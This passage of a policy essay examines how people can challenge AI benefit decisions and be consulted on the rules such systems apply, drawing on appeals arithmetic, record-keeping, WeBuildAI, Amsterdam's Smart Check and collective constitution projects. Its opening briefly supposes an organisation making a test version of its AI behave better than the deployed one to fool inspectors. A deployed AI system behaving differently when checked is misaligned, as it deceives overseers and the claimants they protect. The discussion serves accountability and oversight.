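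The roofer could use such a test to find out which facts would change his result, but someone who is able to work might use it to find out what to lie about. The office can limit that risk by requiring evidence for any changed fact before it pays. Someone who learned that "ten minutes" is the winning answer would still need a doctor's report. The organisation might also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests, so inspectors would have to compare the two without warning.

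An organisation can also make access useless by sending 900 unsorted pages a week before the deadline. It should mark the passages its decision relied on but still provide the rest, because the AI may have ignored an important page.

### A statement that reaches the reviewer

In the story of Kim's loan, an appeal allowed either new information or a new human reviewer, but a real office can offer both. The August draft did this by requiring that people be able to say why they wanted a review, identify the information they disputed and add evidence.

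The office has to decide how people can make their statements. Some claimants will prefer to write, but the roofer may explain himself better aloud. An AI interviewer could turn his answers into a statement for him to correct. A form that accepts only "wrong data" or "technical fault" as grounds for a challenge would exclude his argument about a full working week, because every fact in his file could be right.

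The August draft had a similar weakness. In one of its examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms only that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff. This may be adequate for a shop card with a fixed cutoff. But if the office reviewed the roofer's case this way, it would confirm that the AI had applied the office's reading of the rule without considering whether that reading was right.

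A sham review is easiest to spot in the reviewer's reply. The August draft required reviewers to give reasons that addressed the person's own evidence instead of reciting the system's general logic. If the replies to two appeals could be swapped without either claimant noticing, the reviewer probably didn't use the claimants' statements.

### A reviewer who can say no

A reviewer needs authority, knowledge and time. The August draft called for a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision, didn't work under the person who had, understood the subject, and was safe from pressure or retaliation by managers. Crenshaw replies that Colorado's statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, thought the draft rules still let organisations avoid responsibility.

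Reviewers' time costs less than one might expect, because most people don't appeal. If the office received 3,450 appeals a year and spent an hour on each, it would need fewer than two full-time reviewers. At the earlier price of $100 a review, the appeals would cost $345,000 a year.

It is harder to tell whether reviewers think for themselves. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that Colorado's final rules for its law presume a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at the score before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the person deciding considered, how long they had and whether they were free to disagree. Crenshaw had objected to an October version in which agreement between the human and the machine helped trigger the presumption, because a careful person may reach the same answer independently.

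That objection is a good one. If the AI is right in 98% of cases and an independent official in 92%, and they make mistakes in different cases, they will agree about 90% of the time:

**0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.08 ≈ 90%**

Frequent agreement is therefore poor evidence of human-washing. A better test is how reviewers respond when the AI is wrong. The office could mix 100 old refusals that it knows were mistaken into the reviewers' normal work. Reviewers who think for themselves should catch most of them, while those who sign without checking will catch none. The office could also ask reviewers to write down their own view before they see the AI's.

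The August draft would have banned automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. Such a ban would stop the AI from influencing the person who checks its decision. But it might also stop a reviewer from using a different AI to find a scan on page 600 of the file, which could leave the claimant worse off.

Reviewers also need a deadline. The August draft gave them 45 days and, where possible, put the decision on hold in the meantime. A hold protects someone who is about to lose a benefit, but it doesn't help the roofer, who has never received one, because suspending a refusal doesn't pay him anything. He would need a provisional payment, and the office would have to decide whether to ask for it back if he lost. If it did ask, some people with good cases would be afraid to accept the money.

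### When reviewers make things worse

Even honest and independent reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that 40% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 10% of correctly refused ones, and that reviewers get 8% of appeals wrong, the same error rate as the old officials. The table shows what happens now and what would happen if a better AI still refused 30,000 claims, but only 100 of them wrongly.

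| | 1,500 wrong refusals | 100 wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 600 | 40 |
| Appeals from people correctly refused | 2,850 | 2,990 |
| Wrong refusals fixed | 552 | 37 |
| Correct refusals wrongly reversed | 228 | 239 |
| Change in the office's total errors | −324 | +202 |

With the present AI, appeals remove 324 errors a year. With the better AI, the same reviewers working just as carefully add 202, because nearly everyone who appeals is someone the AI was right to refuse. If reviewers are equally likely to err in either direction, appeals reduce the number of errors only when:

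**share of appeals that are justified > reviewers' error rate**

At present, 17% of appeals are justified, well above 8%. With the better AI, 1.3% are. On these assumptions, appeals do more harm than good when there are fewer than about 640 wrong refusals.

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but some may be worse than others. Someone wrongly refused can lose their home, while a wrong payment costs the public some money. With the better AI, reviewers wrongly reverse about 6.5 refusals for each wrong refusal they correct, so appeals would still be worthwhile if we judge a wrong refusal to be at least 6.5 times as bad as a wrong payment.

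The figures also show why an office can't judge its appeals by how many succeed. With the better AI, reviewers would reverse about 9% of the refusals they looked at, but 87% of those reversals would be mistakes. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. It would be safer to check whether reviewers reverse the right cases, which is another reason to give them some files with known answers.

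The office could respond to this problem in several ways. The next table shows what some of them would do with 100 wrong refusals.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals fixed | Correct refusals wrongly reversed | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer considers every appeal | 37 | 239 | +202 |
| Appeals need new evidence or a specific argument | 29 | 48 | +18 |
| Reviewers err in only 1% of cases | 40 | 30 | −10 |
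| Two reviewers must agree to reverse | 34 | 19 | −15 |

The second row assumes that 80% of the wrongly refused people who appeal have something new to offer, compared with 20% of the others. This filter prevents most of the bad reversals, but it also turns away eight of the 40 people with good cases. With the present AI it would turn away 120 people with good cases, which is a strong reason not to use it yet. If the office adopts a filter, it should accept a new argument as well as a new document. Otherwise the roofer, whose documents the office read correctly, would never get past it.

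Better reviewers would solve the problem directly, but they would need an error rate below 1.3% when reviewing the better AI's decisions. Few human reviewers are likely to manage that on disputed disability claims. A second AI might, if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first, though people who want a human to hear them would get less from it.

Requiring two reviewers to agree works well and adds little work, because the second reviewer reads only the 276 cases that the first wants to reverse. The figures assume that the two make mistakes independently, but in practice the same misleading letter might fool both, so the real benefit would be smaller. The second reviewer should be a colleague who reads the case afresh. If reviewers needed a manager's permission to reverse a refusal but not to uphold one, they would soon start upholding refusals to avoid the extra trouble.

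Or the office could accept the extra errors in order to respect people. With one reviewer and the better AI, the 202 extra errors, at $10,000 each, and the reviews together cost about $770 per appeal. Someone who agrees with Waldron might pay that, although the money could otherwise go to disabled people. With two reviewers, the net cost falls to about $60 per appeal, including the second reading. Adding a second reviewer therefore lets the office give people a genuine review for much less money, which makes the choice between accuracy and respect much easier.

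Colorado's August draft would have presumed a review to be reasonable when someone had suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, but an organisation could have rebutted this by showing that a review couldn't change the result. An instrumentalist would approve of this exception. The dignity argument counts against it, because it takes the right to a review away from people who were correctly refused, whose case instrumentalists find hardest to explain. It is also hard to know, before doing a review, that it would change nothing.

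### Putting things right

*Beyond Explanation* lists five ways a challenge can fail, and the last is winning without getting a remedy. A credit bureau might admit a mistake but never update its record. If the roofer wins, he should get the benefit backdated to when it would have started, plus compensation for any other losses the delay caused. The office should also correct his record and tell any other agency that relied on the error.

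The office should then look for other people with the same problem. If one of the 60 wrongly refused people with the rare illness wins an appeal, the office should find out why the AI was wrong and check the other 299 claimants with the illness, rather than just paying that person and closing the file. An office that keeps losing appeals for the same reason is using them to deal with people who complain, while leaving the mistake uncorrected for everyone else.

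When a reviewer reverses one of the AI's decisions, the office should establish what went wrong and change the system only if it finds a fault. Training the AI on every reversal would teach it to repeat the reviewers' mistakes, because 228 of the present 780 reversals (29%) are wrong, and with the better AI most would be.

Sometimes the rule itself will be at fault. If reviewers accept the roofer's argument that desk work means a full working week, the office should apply that reading to everyone rather than leave it to whoever reviews the next appeal.

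### A record made at the time

The right to challenge an AI's decision depends on someone being able to find out later what the AI did. Brandes argues that a good record lets a reader explain a decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. He derives ten questions from these uses that a reader should be able to answer from the record. His cases concern things such as images and data labels, but the questions also suit a disability claim.

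| Question | What the roofer's record might say |
|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | The roofer says his back prevents him from working |
| Why did it need a decision? | The law doesn't say how many hours of desk work count |
| What material did the decision use? | The application form and medical records up to 3 March |
| Who or what decided? | Version 12 of the office's AI |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The desk-work rule, which the AI took to include part-time work |
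| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this claim only |
| What does the result not show? | That he is exaggerating his pain |
| What has to stay true for it to hold? | His back gets no worse and the rule stays the same |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, by running version 12 on the stored file |
| How can he challenge it? | By phone, by post or online, on any ground of fact or law |

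The second and fifth answers would help him most. They show that someone had to choose how to read the rule, which a letter saying "you can do desk work" would hide. Organisations seem reluctant to record such things. Only two of the 25 platform statements Brandes examined had any free text about why the matter needed a decision, what the result depended on, whether anyone could repeat it or how to challenge it.

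The office should make the record when it decides. US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, and Brandes notes that the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. The same rule would be useful for AI. If a reviewer asks the AI two months later why it refused the roofer, it may produce an excellent argument that played no part in the refusal. Each time the roofer answered one argument, the AI could then produce a better one.

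Software can only partly check that a record is complete. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three sample records. A standard format check caught the 51 that lacked a required section and missed the other 113. It also accepted a record whose rule, limits and route of challenge were all blank. His stricter checks could detect blanks and contradictions, but a false record can still pass them. He cites a survey in which some practitioners described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

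An inspector therefore has to compare some records with evidence the office doesn't control. The roofer could keep a copy of everything he sent, and the clinic has its own notes. If the record lists a letter from his doctor among the things the AI considered, the inspector can run version 12 again without the letter to see whether the decision changes, as long as the office has kept that version.

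## How to consult people on the rules an AI applies

An appeal can't help the roofer if the office applied the desk-work rule correctly and he thinks the rule itself is unfair. Suppose, as before, that 6,000 of the office's 28,500 "correct" refusals went to people like him. If they all appealed, they should all lose, but one change to the rule would settle all their cases. A $500,000 consultation that led to that change would cost about $83 for each person it helped.

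The change itself would cost much more. Paying 6,000 extra benefits of $10,000 a year each would cost $60 million a year, so taxpayers and other claimants have a stake in the rule too. Someone has to decide whom to ask, what they can change, how to combine their views and how to reply.

The timing of consultation also matters. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) argue in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that the governance of new technology is often reactive, which leaves marginalised communities with little power to deal with harms before they happen.

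### Letting people write the rule

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose who got each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more evenly, but this could mean longer drives for its volunteers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to settle this trade-off.

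Researchers worked for a year with three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how long they had waited for a donation. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, then chose whether that rule or the program's model represented them better. Ten chose the program's model and five chose their own rule.

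When a donation comes in, all 23 models rank the possible recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each recipient points based on its place in each ranking. With three recipients, for example, first place gets two points, second place one and third place none. The algorithm then orders the recipients by total points, and a member of staff makes the final choice from the top twelve.

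Almost all the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, so the votes are not equal. On average, participants gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since there were only three staff members, each had about five times as much influence as each person from a recipient organisation.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

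| Measure | Staff's actual choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 is perfectly equal and 100 is the maximum) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm therefore did better than the staff on both sides of the trade-off, at least in simulation. But choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the charity could have shared food more evenly without consulting anyone. *WeBuildAI* also doesn't compare the algorithm with one that the staff designed alone. Some of the improvement may have come from automating the choice rather than from consulting people.

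In interviews, participants said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in the charity. But they were volunteers talking to researchers they had come to know, and there was no comparison group. Openness can also reveal disagreement. *WeBuildAI* reports that one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food.

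### Who counts as affected

The people who eat the food had no say in the algorithm, and pantry staff represented them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them.

Kiva, a non-profit that has lent to six million people, made a similar choice when it considered what would make its loan recommendations fair. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops the researchers ran with nine Kiva employees, some of whom worked closely with lenders or with the local organisations that support borrowers. The researchers chose employees because they understand the trade-offs and will make the decisions. Those are good reasons to include employees, but not to leave borrowers out.

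People who speak for a group can be wrong about what its members value. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave as much weight to recipients' needs as to short drives. One staff member suggested that she had mostly been hearing from the people who minded driving.

To find out how the rules work in practice, the benefits office should recruit claimants with different conditions and pay them for taking part. A random sample of the public would include too few of these people. If 2% of adults claim disability benefits, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 claimants and probably nobody with the rare illness that comes and goes. The office could still use a random sample to ask how much the public is willing to spend.

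It also needs to reach people who never applied because they thought the rules excluded them. A consultation that starts from its list of claimants will miss them.

Some AI decisions affect almost everyone. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published its plans in 2026, wants to make community assemblies part of international AI governance. On a smaller scale, six universities have already let students help make their rules on AI (People Powered, *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?*).

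### What is open to change

Amsterdam's attempt to use an algorithm in its welfare system is unusually close to the benefits office example. In 2019, the city began designing the algorithm, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. In autumn 2021, it presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates.

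According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council told the city to stop, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to particular variables, such as age. The city removed age and cut the number of variables but carried on, and the council stopped taking part.

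The city was open to changing the algorithm's design, but the council mainly objected to having the algorithm at all. Council members could reasonably feel both that they had influenced the system and that nobody had listened to them.

The first working model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team corrected for this and ran a pilot in 2023. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists who investigated the project judged it neither fair nor effective. In November 2023 the alderman responsible stopped it, 20 months after the council advised the city to stop it.

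The council's advice looks good in hindsight, although the project's manager doubted that the council would ever have approved the project. Human caseworkers were also biased. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and ending the project left those biases in place. A consultation on whether to use an algorithm should therefore show people how the existing system treats them, so that they can compare it with the algorithm.

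The benefits office could tell people exactly which decisions are open:

| Decision | Who can change it | Open in this consultation? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people who can do desk work should get the benefit | The legislature | No, but the office will pass on what people say |
| Whether "desk work" means a full working week | The office | Yes |
| How to treat conditions that come and go | The office | Yes |
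| Whether an AI should make the first decision | The office | Yes, until it signs the contract |
| Whether the AI may use a claimant's race | Nobody, because the law forbids it | No |

Publishing the table lets people object if an office marks only minor matters as open, which it may be tempted to do. If an office privately decided what desk work means and then asked claimants only about the wording of its letters, it would not really be consulting them.

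### How to combine people's views

In a consultation, a good argument can be a reason to change a rule even if only one person makes it. But people often disagree about values, and then the organisers need some way to combine their views.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to choose between possible responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write one. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that were offensive or out of scope, which left 275.

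A simple majority vote could have let one large group outvote everyone else. The researchers therefore used voting patterns to sort people into two opinion groups, then multiplied the groups' levels of support:

**group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree**

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.77 and the statement would pass. If everyone in group A agreed but only half of group B did, the score would be 0.5 and the statement would fail. Because group A was nearly twice as large as group B, about 82% of all participants would have supported that failed statement.

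This protects a minority only if it is big enough to form a group. Suppose 5% of participants are disabled, spread evenly across both groups, and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and pass easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also notes that the process involves a kind of majority rule. A benefits office that relied on such a score could adopt a rule that nearly every claimant opposed.

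About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making responses accessible, including to disabled people. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, a model trained on the public's did about as well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. In 2024, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution.

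Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. That would be a serious gap for a benefits office, because almost everyone supports both helping people who can't work and not paying people who can, but they disagree about the cases in between.

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, study a stricter kind of equality for repeated decisions. Each of *N* people controls 1/*N* of the probability of the outcome and must put all of it on their favourite option. This gives people decision control as well as voice.

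Giving people equal control can leave them all worse off than a compromise would. Suppose three people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and 0 to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. Under equal control, each favourite has a one-third chance of being chosen and the compromise has none, so each person can expect only about 0.33 instead of 0.9. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses to keep influence equal, though the losses in their tests were small.

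This method might suit a charity that has to decide every day who gets the bread, but it would be a bad way to set a benefits rule, because two people with the same back injury could get different answers by chance. The office needs one rule, so some people won't get the rule they prefer.

### Replying to people

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible AI responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. An AI then ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

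People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposals to change the Spec and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It published the data and an account of its decisions.

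That is a better reply than people get from many consultations. But 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI compared responses two at a time, random rankings would agree half the time. The AI that applied the Spec had also learned from human preference data, which may have pushed its rankings towards what people like. And a minority could have disagreed with most of the Spec even though the average was 80%.

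OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept. It acknowledges as a limitation that it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It could have checked with fairly little effort by showing the proposals to even 100 of the same people. The company also says it is less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-level rules. These rules may most need expert judgement, but they are also where OpenAI has the most power over its users.

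The benefits office could publish a reply like this: "Many of you said that two hours at a desk is not a job. We agree, and from March we will count people as able to work only if they can work a full week. Some of you asked us to consider whether desk jobs exist nearby. The law doesn't allow this, so we have sent your comments to the minister." The roofer could then see how the office responded to his argument, even if he disagreed with the answer.

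### When an AI reads the responses

A large consultation produces more text than officials can easily read. At three minutes each, 50,000 responses would take one person 2,500 hours to read, which is more than a year's work. The UK government has built an AI tool called Consult that sorts written responses into themes for officials to check. In 2025 it tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which had received over 2,000 responses, and reported that the results closely matched those of officials.

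Close agreement with human coders shows that an AI can count common views, but it is weak evidence that the AI can recognize unusual ones. Suppose 5 of 2,000 people make the roofer's point about a full working week, and the AI files them under "unhappy with refusals". If it sorts everyone else correctly, it will agree with the officials 99.75% of the time and still miss the most useful argument in the consultation.

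OpenAI found a similar weakness when it used an AI to turn people's comments into proposed rules. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the AI-led method missed this preference. OpenAI also worries that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate, because people find those parts harder to interpret.

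When an AI sorts the responses to a consultation, whether each person has been heard depends on how officials use the results. On Fuller's account, a person takes part only if someone weighs their reasons. Officials who are told only that "412 people wanted looser rules" can't weigh the argument of a roofer who was one of them. If the AI instead sends his argument to the officials drafting the rule, and they answer it, he has taken part even though no official read his original letter.

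An AI may do this better than tired officials who skim the last 10,000 responses. The office can test this by adding 50 invented responses with unusual but good arguments and counting how many reach the people drafting the rule. It could also send each person the AI's summary of their response and let them correct it, as the AI arbitrator does with the parties to a dispute.

Some people will still want a human to read what they wrote. The argument from reciprocity partly supports them, but reciprocity is easier to satisfy at this stage. As long as humans decide the rule, they can listen to a selection of claimants in person and use the AI for the rest.

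### Duties to inform and consult

The law more often requires organisations to tell people about AI than to consult them. Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work, but not to consult them. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, but only the Act's non-binding introduction suggests involving representatives of those groups.

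Two other EU laws go further. Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires an organisation assessing the risks of using personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which gives it wide discretion not to. The Platform Work Directive is stronger. It requires companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing automated management systems or substantially changing them. The representatives can bring in an expert, whom larger platforms must pay for. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

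US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. But this duty doesn't cover rules that only interpret existing law. If an office decided that two hours at a desk was enough to count as "able to work", it could say it was only interpreting the phrase, and so avoid consulting the public on the question the roofer cares about.

That exemption is hard to defend when an AI will apply an interpretation to 100,000 people. In the past, different officials might have read an unclear phrase differently, and their readings would have partly averaged out. An AI can apply a single reading to everyone from its first day.

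### Objections to "democratizing AI"

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that more public participation in decisions about AI is mostly a bad idea. He thinks the demand for it has weak foundations, because AI often doesn't raise the kind of question about legitimacy that participation is supposed to settle. This is plausible for software that recommends films, but much less so for an office that uses state power to decide who gets an income.

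He also thinks that participation duplicates the work of legislatures, agencies and courts, which already govern what AI does. The Amsterdam case partly supports him, since elected politicians ended Smart Check through the ordinary political process. But they did so after years of work, and partly because of the same concerns about discrimination that the Participation Council had raised. Elected politicians also can't vote on an interpretation of "desk work" they don't know about.

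Another of his objections is that participation takes time and money, which leads to injustice because some people have more of both. In *WeBuildAI*, for example, the full process took four or five sessions over a year, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out. Of the 16 who gave their details, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Paying people and visiting them at home would help, but a claimant in constant pain will still find it harder to take part than a charity's policy officer. This is a good reason to hold a few serious consultations rather than ask people about everything.

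Himmelreich also warns that participation can be morally short-sighted. OpenAI's participants considered one prompt at a time, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if millions of people received political messages written to persuade them. OpenAI considered such effects in its internal review. Expert review is a reasonable remedy, but it returns the final decision to the organisation, which must then explain why it overruled the people it consulted.

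Finally, he doubts that participation is the right response to the injustices that motivate calls for it. A consultation won't give the roofer a job he can do. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that govern AI more democratic than involve more people in more decisions. Much of what the benefits office should do fits this view, because a public agency that consults on its rules and answers to a legislature is a fairly traditional institution. His objections apply most to companies that invite the public to help shape a product and then call the result democratic.

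### What the voice studies support

Most of the voice experiments concerned decisions about a person's own work, money or case, so their results may not apply to consultations on rules. One person among 100,000 has little chance of changing a rule, and may feel less insulted at not being asked, because a rule doesn't single them out.

With that caution, the experiments support consulting people before the rule is fixed. In the 1990 study, students thought it fairer to speak before the experimenter set their goal than after. There is also a practical reason to ask early, whether or not the student results generalize. Once an office has trained and tested an AI on one interpretation of the rule, changing the interpretation means redoing much of that work, which gives the staff a reason to resist.

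The studies also support telling people which decisions aren't open to change. People tend to resent being asked and then ignored, and they judge a procedure's fairness partly by what they expected from it. Stating the limits clearly should therefore prevent some disappointment, but the studies didn't test this in consultations. If Amsterdam had said at the start that it would build the algorithm regardless, its council might have refused to take part, but the city would at least have learned how strongly the council's members objected.

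The evidence for publishing what changed and why is somewhat more direct. Esaiasson's work on politicians found that listening and explaining increased acceptance when people believed the politicians had paid attention. Henning and Langenbach found that specific reasons made refusals seem fairer, though the letters in their study were about individual cases. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations produce no visible results.

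The Swedish experiments suggest that even a good consultation may not make people accept a rule they oppose. The office therefore shouldn't judge its consultation by whether people who oppose the rule stop objecting. It could instead ask an outsider to pick ten changes to the draft rule and try to trace each one to something a claimant wrote.
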